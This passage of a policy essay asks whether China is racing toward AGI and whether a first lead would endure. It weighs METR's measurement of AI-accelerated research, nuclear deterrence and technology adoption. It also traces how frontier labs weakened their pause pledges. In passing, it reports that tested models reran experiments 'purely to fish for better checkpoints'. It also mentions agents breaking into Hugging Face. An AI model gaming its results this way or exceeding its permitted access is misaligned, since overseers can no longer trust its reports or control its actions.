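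Chinese policy does respond to American policy. Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina collection that Beijing wrote its previous five-year plan before the chip controls and treated chips and AI as ordinary parts of modernisation. The new plan focuses much more on security and breaking bottlenecks. So far, though, the response has been to build a supply chain that Washington cannot cut, which China would want with or without AGI. ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 also gave Chinese leaders good reasons to take AI more seriously, regardless of what Americans were saying.

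Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race has damaged the debate inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

American talk of a race is more likely to affect when China starts racing than whether it ever does. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that supporters of racing often justify skipping diplomacy by claiming that China would race whatever the United States did. That claim is believable for a late stage, when AI is visibly speeding up its own development and governments would notice whatever American officials said. It is less believable for 2025, when Chinese leaders could see the same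 models as everyone else and chose AI Plus. Even a two-year delay would be worth having if safety researchers used the time well.

### What would settle the question

ChinaTalk said two changes would alter its verdict: a radical concentration of resources by the government or major investors, and a different tone in their public statements. The five-year plan makes the first change easier to watch for. If the feasibility studies lead to one huge cluster reserved for a single developer, especially while hospitals and factories are short of chips, Beijing will have put AGI ahead of the applications it has promised. An equally large cluster that rents capacity to thousands of firms would mean Beijing had put those applications first.

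A change in how officials talk about AGI would be stronger evidence of a race if it appeared in the government's annual work report rather than in a speech. The report could include AGI with a budget, a deadline and a ministry in charge, or the state could add AGI to its national science and technology "major projects", the category for its largest research commitments. Officials would also need to make clear that they meant AI able to match people at most mental work, because the Chinese term alone would not make that clear.

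Secrecy would be another sign. If DeepSeek and its competitors all stopped publishing research and releasing weights at about the same time, and their best-known scientists stopped appearing in public, a state project would be a likely explanation. Export limits on advanced models, which Chinese authorities were reportedly considering in July 2026, are weaker evidence, since a government might impose them for commercial reasons or in response to US controls.

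## Would reaching AGI first bring lasting advantage?

China does not seem to be racing to AGI, so if anyone builds it in the next few years, it will probably be an American company. How much that would benefit the United States depends on whether AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if it doesn't, losing the race is much less frightening, because nobody can dominate the losers and they may catch up in time.

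People who expect a lasting advantage think an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, would turn a small lead into a large one. They expect the leader would then use its AI to speed up science and industry, and turn the results into military or economic dominance.

### How a small lead could grow

Suppose developer A is six "ordinary months" ahead of developer B, where an ordinary month is the amount of progress a developer made in a month before AI began to help. If both work at the same speed, A stays six ordinary months ahead. If A's research suddenly becomes three times as fast and B's does not, A makes 36 ordinary months of progress in the next year while B makes 12, so A's lead grows to 30.

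That assumes B never gets the same help. But if A's research is faster because its models are good, B's should speed up too once its models are as good as A's were at the start. B gets there in six months and then makes 18 months of progress in the rest of the year. The table counts ordinary months from B's starting point.

| Case | A after a year | B after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at ordinary speed | 18 | 12 | 6 |
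| A three times as fast, B never speeds up | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| Both speed up threefold at the same level of capability | 42 | 24 | 18 |

In the last case, B is still six months behind, but the gap between the two systems' capabilities has tripled because B now takes six months to make what used to be 18 months of progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that AI improves too smoothly for any single step to bring dominance. They suggest that a system at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, but not rivals who are only slightly behind. If so, a six-month lead gives little advantage at ordinary speed but could give a large one if research became many times faster.

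### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

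The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had hardly sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos.

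Reasoning models are another possible explanation for faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up on three of four measures and links it to these models, which improved two to three times as fast as others. But reasoning models were already on sale in January 2025, well inside METR's comparison period, so they don't easily explain a further speed-up after October. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

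Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose half of a company's normal progress comes from adding compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

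rate of finding better methods = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same chips, tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. People may well overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's figure is rough, so the close match is weak evidence for either number. Her calculation shows how much chips limit research, since under her assumptions ten times the labour only doubles the pace.

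Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI can do the harder task of making a discovery without people. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new way of improving a model after its main training. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for how slowly its method ran, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

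Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments to get better results by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

METR's finding and this one are compatible. Suppose choosing ideas and checking results take a tenth of a researcher's time, and AI makes the other nine tenths instant. The researcher is then ten times as fast, but can't get any faster until AI can be trusted with the last tenth. The models in Owen and Bye's test failed at roughly that part of the work. So a doubling has probably happened at one company, but the runaway growth required for a decisive advantage still depends on AI learning to judge research well.

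### Forecasts of AGI

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks that will happen soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI.

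These forecasts have changed a lot. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for a milestone in automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group said its expectations had hardly changed, and even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's report would imply three months later. That report was the biggest single reason for the November revision. The forecast is therefore mostly an interpretation of METR's finding, and would be less credible if that finding were in doubt.

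Earlier forecasts were much further apart. In RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero".

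The evidence since then favours Brundage, at least on direction, though his timing may be too early. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### How a lead could leak away

A model's weights are a file, so a spy who copies it gets years of work at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, where a company at the top level could resist the best-resourced states. They put AI companies at level two or three and think reaching level four or five will take much more than a few months of quick fixes. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe the weights.

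Brundage thinks compute would be the main limit on what other states could do with a stolen AI model. In Cotra's simple model, a project with a tenth of the leader's AI researchers and a tenth of its experimental chips would find better methods at a tenth of the rate. After stealing the leader's AI, it would start level and then soon fall behind again. But it could also steal each new AI the leader built. A large stock of chips therefore protects a lead only partly, and a leader with poor security would have to regain its lead after each theft.

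Followers can also catch up legally. Brundage and a co-author, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue that each further gain takes more compute and data than the last, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than reaching it. A follower can also train on the outputs of the leader's model. The leader's best defense is to keep its strongest model for its own research, where outsiders can't query it. Anthropic said its redactions aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks ideas alone are worth protecting.

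Open-weight models make imitation even easier. As long as developers near the frontier keep releasing their models openly, everyone else is only months behind. That would change if those developers decided their next model was too valuable to share, and a government that believed AGI would bring a decisive advantage would want them to withhold it.

The leading American companies are also close to one another. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Epoch AI's general capability index in November 2026, which makes it unlikely that either company could dominate the other soon. This closeness is weaker evidence against an American lead over China, because both companies are American. But the US government could turn a lead shared by rival companies into national power only if it could direct what they do with their models, and in 2026 it relied mostly on voluntary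 promises.

### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Even a very large lead might not let a country dominate one that has nuclear weapons. Political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that AGI would not provide a perfect defence or enable a "splendid first strike" that destroys an enemy's whole arsenal. An attacker can't rehearse such a strike in the real world. The defender can build decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

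The defender has the advantage because it needs only a few warheads to survive. If a country has 300 warheads that can reach the United States and a surprise attack destroys 99% of them, three remain. An American president would have to risk losing three cities by relying on an AI system that had never carried out such an attack.

One main reply is that AI might build a missile defence that lets nothing through, or find submarines and mobile missile launchers that are now hard to track, which Rendall and colleagues report some analysts fear. The other is that AI might win by cyberattack, which needs no factories. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

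Fearon's argument is stronger for any lead the evidence now supports. Leopold Aschenbrenner's model for victory is the 1991 Gulf War, which he estimates involved a technological gap of 20 or 30 years. If both sides speed up when they reach the same level of capability, a six-month lead becomes a gap of 20 years' ordinary progress only if research runs 40 times as fast as it used to. At METR's estimate of twice as fast, the gap is one year. The comparison is loose because progress in AI is different from progress in weapons, but it shows how much acceleration Aschenbrenner's argument needs. At 40 times the old speed, nobody could be confident that today's countermeasures would still work.

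LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that AGI is a grave danger whoever wins if it undermines deterrence. Karl Mueller points out in the RAND collection that fear alone could also do damage, since a government might attack to prevent a first strike that was never possible.

Kreps is more hopeful. She thinks most of the danger lies in a long period when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that AGI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. A quick transition that rivals could observe would therefore be safer. But she assumes governments can observe each other's progress. METR needed special access to see inside one American company and could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded it, so a foreign government would probably know much less.

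However, deterrence doesn't stop a country from collapsing or losing power. The Soviet Union fell apart in 1991 with thousands of nuclear warheads. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if it merely stops being a great power, which could happen without an American invasion. A country could therefore gain a great deal from AGI through its economy if it could put AGI to use before others did.

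### Invention against adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that countries become powerful by inventing a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift the balance of power through decades of adoption across many industries, and that the country with enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology everywhere gains the most. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and became the leading economic power.

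Ding and Allan Dafoe made a related argument about armies in 2023. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, the history of earlier technologies makes it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. AI would bring important gains, but military strength would still depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed slowly. Lindsay adds that armies can automate sensing and shooting more easily than judgement about what a war is for.

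If adoption takes 20 years, a six-month head start hardly matters. Rivals will have the same technology for most of that time, and whoever adopts it better will win. China's AI Plus plan fits this view well. So does David Sacks's emphasis on market share, though selling chips abroad is different from using AI well at home.

AGI might be adopted faster than electricity was because it could help install itself. It might redesign factories, write the software that connects it to old systems and train staff, replacing much of the skilled labour whose scarcity slowed earlier technologies. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If adoption also became ten times faster, a 20-year adoption period would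 shrink to two years, and a lead of a year or more could be very valuable.

Tenfold faster adoption is probably too optimistic for the economy as a whole. A hospital can't adopt a treatment ten times faster if the trials require five years of patient follow-up, and a shipyard still needs time to cut steel. But software companies, banks and cyber forces have few such limits. Ding's argument is therefore strong for industrial and military production but much weaker for anything that runs entirely on computers, where being first could bring an advantage before rivals had time to copy.

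### Which victory is within reach

METR's evidence suggests that the winner could gain a large but temporary lead in capability. That lead could help with cyber defence or scientific research, and could allow more time for safety work. It would be most useful to a country with plenty of chips and good security, so American officials have a better reason to protect models from theft than to rush out the next one.

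Theft and imitation make it unlikely that any country would be the only one with AGI for long. Fearon's argument counts against the most ambitious goal, military domination of nuclear powers. That would require a far greater acceleration of AI progress than anyone has measured, a leader that kept its methods secret throughout, and a way around countermeasures that are already familiar. Such domination can't be ruled out if AI takes over research completely, but a government would be unwise to plan on it.

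Ding's evidence supports the view that countries can win by adopting AI, a process that has no end point and that several countries could do well at the same time. For now, adoption is the safest strategy for most governments because it is useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047. If AI learns to do both research and the work of adoption, the first country to develop such AI would gain more than Ding's historical evidence suggests.

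## Has competition weakened the companies' safety commitments?

A developer can use a lead over its rivals to make its models safe only if it is willing to stop. In May 2024 most of the companies trying to build AGI promised to stop if a model became too dangerous. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn such promises, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic has said that competition was one of its reasons, but several of the changes have explanations that have little to do with competitors. Companies also tightened some safeguards over the same period.

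### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also agreed to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

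The companies would choose their own thresholds, though under the text it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed one. They could also change their approach later if they published their reasons. That clause covers the paragraph containing the promise to stop, so a company could argue that it may abandon that promise if it explains why. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

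### Who kept the promise

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. As of March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve that had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs close to the deadline, and xAI's was only a draft.

Six signatories had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI). IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. Nine months later the number of published policies was still twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

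The published frameworks were also incomplete. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least part of what they had promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

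These scores look worse than they are, because AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that airlines developed over decades. But a company that copied the best existing policy on every point would have scored 54%, so not knowing what to do explains only part of the shortfall. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest.

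None of the twelve companies reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify, a result directly relevant to the Seoul text. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which make it hard to show that a company has exceeded its limit. The frameworks were even weaker on loss of control, where the median score for planned safeguards was 6% and most companies described research they hoped to do.

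### The rival clauses of 2025

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The company announced a new provision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025): "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

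Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that refuses 60%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since anyone who wanted help could already get it from the rival. The condition about overall risk is therefore easiest to meet when the rival's safeguards are weakest. The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is a stronger restraint, because OpenAI would have to defend its decision to customers and governments.

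Like OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind measured their duties against other companies' behaviour. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, released later in 2025, allowed the company to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Stelling and colleagues warn that under such rules, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that a fixed standard would penalise whichever company kept to it.

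In the same revision, Google DeepMind also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the new one has only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". In August xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, though companies are supposed to give one under the Seoul text. The companies may have made the changes because of competition, or because their lawyers wanted fewer written commitments.

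Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model's limits and safety tests, until April 16. It published a fuller report at the end of April. Google said the March release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this.

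The signatories had agreed to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly but had set no deadline, so Google can say that it kept its word. The delay still defeated much of the purpose of reporting, because people used the model for three weeks before they could read how Google had tested it. Google did not give competition as a reason. Haste is a plausible explanation, since every large developer was releasing reasoning models that spring, but nobody has shown that it caused the delay.

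There is a little more evidence of haste at OpenAI. The Decoder noted that the April revision came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports are right, competition was affecting the reviews as well as the wording of policies.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required safeguards once a model had certain dangerous abilities. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in wording quoted by PC Gamer.

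On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contains the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and submit some of those reports to outside reviewers. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding and include security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

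Anthropic explicitly gave competition as a reason for the change. It describes a "collective action problem" in which a careful company pauses, careless ones carry on, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement carried by Firstpost.

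Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in an accompanying post. It said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone, quoting a RAND report that called the top level of security "currently not possible".

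Anthropic admits that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise before keeping it had required any great sacrifice. The change is also smaller than some headlines suggested, because the previous policy already had an escape clause. The company said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small.

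Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, provided there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. It will also delay if all competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close contest in which at least one rival lacks strong safeguards, which is what most people mean by a race, so the company remains free to continue in that situation.

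In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's rewrite of the policy as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke promises that people had relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes inside Anthropic but did not work there when it made the original commitments, thinks that such specific commitments were a mistake and that public goals work better.

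Anthropic's argument is the usual objection to pausing alone, and a serious one. But every competitor can make the same argument, which leaves the companies in the same trust dilemma as rival states. A firm promise from one company would at least have shown the others, and governments, that somebody was willing to accept the disadvantages of pausing.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in up to six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall grades from the last two editions and two of the six area grades from the latest.

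| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
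| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including plans to keep it under control. The grades in that column were also low in the earlier winter edition, as *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported.

Between the two editions, four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. Some of the changes were slight. OpenAI, for example, averaged 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use of AI, and one new expert to the panel. Any of these changes could have lowered a company's grade even if its safety policy had not changed.

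The index has other weaknesses. The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and cannot verify it. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of these experts are well known for speaking about the dangers of advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls.

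The index's ranking is more trustworthy than its grades, because Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first using a different method and different judges. Neither assessment can show why a company scored as it did. The panel's finding about the pause pledges is the most useful part of the index on that question, and readers can check it against the companies' published policies.

### Safeguards that became stricter

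In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which its policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. The company says it did this alone and at reasonable cost. In July OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added the protections its framework required. Both companies acted while competing fiercely, and either could have claimed that its tests were inconclusive.

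On May 14, just before its ASL-3 security standard took effect, Anthropic made the standard slightly easier to meet by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers it must stop. The company explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users finding ways round the safeguards, and that theft by an employee would add little to it. This is a reasonable argument about risk, but the timing was convenient for Anthropic.

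Outside testing also increased. During 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let the American and British government institutes attack their safeguards, and fixed flaws the testers found. The Future of Life Institute lists external testing among OpenAI's strengths. But the companies still decide how much access to give, and none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined commits a company to letting outside evaluators publish without interference.

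The latest example is harder to interpret. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met this threshold. It based this judgement on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company trying to avoid its own rules would have waited for proof.

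But reaching the threshold now requires less of Anthropic than under the old policy, which would have made it stop if it lacked the required safeguards. Under the February text, Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, assess its models' behaviour and have outsiders review its risk reports. It must delay only in the two situations described above. Anthropic is unlikely to be able to say that no competitor will soon catch up, because OpenAI's best model is about level with its own. The other promise to delay would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence about every rival's safeguards.

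### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's safety commitments also depend on staff who can object when it ignores them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over claims that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the way OpenAI had handled the matter had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

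OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

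Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Both accounts are compatible with the same conflict, which is that an evaluator needs to know how a company trains and monitors its models, and a competitor would pay well for much of that information. A company has more to lose from a leak when competition is close, so it will tend to tighten its confidentiality rules. Staff who are unsure what they are allowed to share may then tell evaluators less than they should.

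The dismissals followed other departures. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson had been in a good position to compare the reports with the company's conduct, though people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff.

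### How much does competition explain?

Companies that weaken their safety commitments have a motive to blame their rivals, because fear of being overtaken sounds better than saying the commitments cost too much. Their stated reasons therefore need to be checked against other possible explanations.

Some of the changes reflect new knowledge. Anthropic learned that fixed thresholds were hard to apply, which is a good reason to replace them with a general duty to show that a model is safe. But that doesn't justify dropping the commitment to pause, because the company could have promised to stop whenever it failed to show that. Other changes reflect different views of risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 after deciding to track only dangers that met five criteria, including that the harm be severe and that it be either immediate or irreversible. One can disagree with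 that judgement without attributing it to competition.

Cost and competition are harder to separate. The highest level of security may be beyond any company's means, with or without rivals, but Anthropic's old policy required it to stop development in that case. A company with no competitors could stop for nine months and keep its customers, while one with four close competitors might lose its customers, its best researchers and its next round of investment. Anthropic's promise was difficult to keep because of the cost, but competition made stopping look worse than breaking it.

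Competition cannot fully explain how companies handled their safety commitments, because companies facing the same rivals behaved differently. Meta's grade improved while xAI's fell. Mistral came last in the index although it was not among the leaders of the race. G42, an Abu Dhabi company well behind the frontier, scored 38% for risk governance in the study by Stelling and colleagues, ahead of OpenAI and far ahead of Google DeepMind at 12%. Companies far from the frontier may find strict promises easy to make because they do not expect to have to keep them. The other differences probably come from the companies' leaders and the priorities they set.

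The companies' policies seldom specify which rivals matter. OpenAI's clause, which appeared three months after DeepSeek released R1, refers to "another frontier AI developer". DeepSeek fits the description because R1's safeguards were weak, but several American developers could fit it too. Anthropic's policy refers to competitors in general. Chinese models were still months behind, so competition among American companies was probably the more immediate pressure.

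China's influence is clearer in the companies' military work and in US policy. Google dropped its pledge on AI weapons in the same post in which it called for democracies to lead AI development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also moved towards military work since 2024. Anthropic complained that US policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth", a shift the White House justified largely by the need to beat China. Without federal rules that applied to every American developer, each company had to decide alone whether to hold back.

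The conditions under which the companies say they would stop also involve China. In mid-2026 OpenAI, like Anthropic, endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. None of the companies offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute notes that each offer depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms all of them can verify.

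## Do safety rules cost a country its lead?

Anthropic said it could not hold itself back while its competitors carried on. A law that bound every American developer would solve that problem within the United States, but it would not bind developers in China. Opponents of AI regulation argue that rules delay new models, take money from research and favour big companies that can afford compliance staff, and that a country with strict rules will therefore lose its lead to a country without them.

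### Europe as a warning

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas argued against AI safety rules when he opened a Senate hearing on May 8, 2025. He asked whether the United States would keep its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe" (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the internet in the 1990s, when it deregulated telecommunications and stopped states from imposing new internet taxes. He thought audits, risk assessments and even official guidance would burden start-ups, and he called companies that supported such measures foolish.

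His evidence was mostly about Europe. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50% larger. EU companies received only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of what American companies got.

Neither figure shows much about the effect of AI rules. Cruz attributed almost all of America's extra growth to technology and shale oil and gas, and light regulation of software had nothing to do with shale. The EU's AI Act can hardly explain the funding gap, because its duties for general-purpose models began three months after he spoke. Older laws such as the GDPR may have contributed. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work *Mutually Assured Deregulation* summarises, accepts that Europe's digital rules impose costs, especially on small firms. But she blames the gap mainly on shallow, fragmented capital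 markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. European developers also wait years for permission to build data centres, and they sell into a market divided by language.

Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. China produced five times as many as Europe even though Chinese companies needed approval before launching a chatbot to the public. Japan has some of the lightest AI rules of any rich country but no rival to OpenAI, so light rules are not enough to create a frontier developer. But these comparisons can't show how many more models Europe would have built without its rules.

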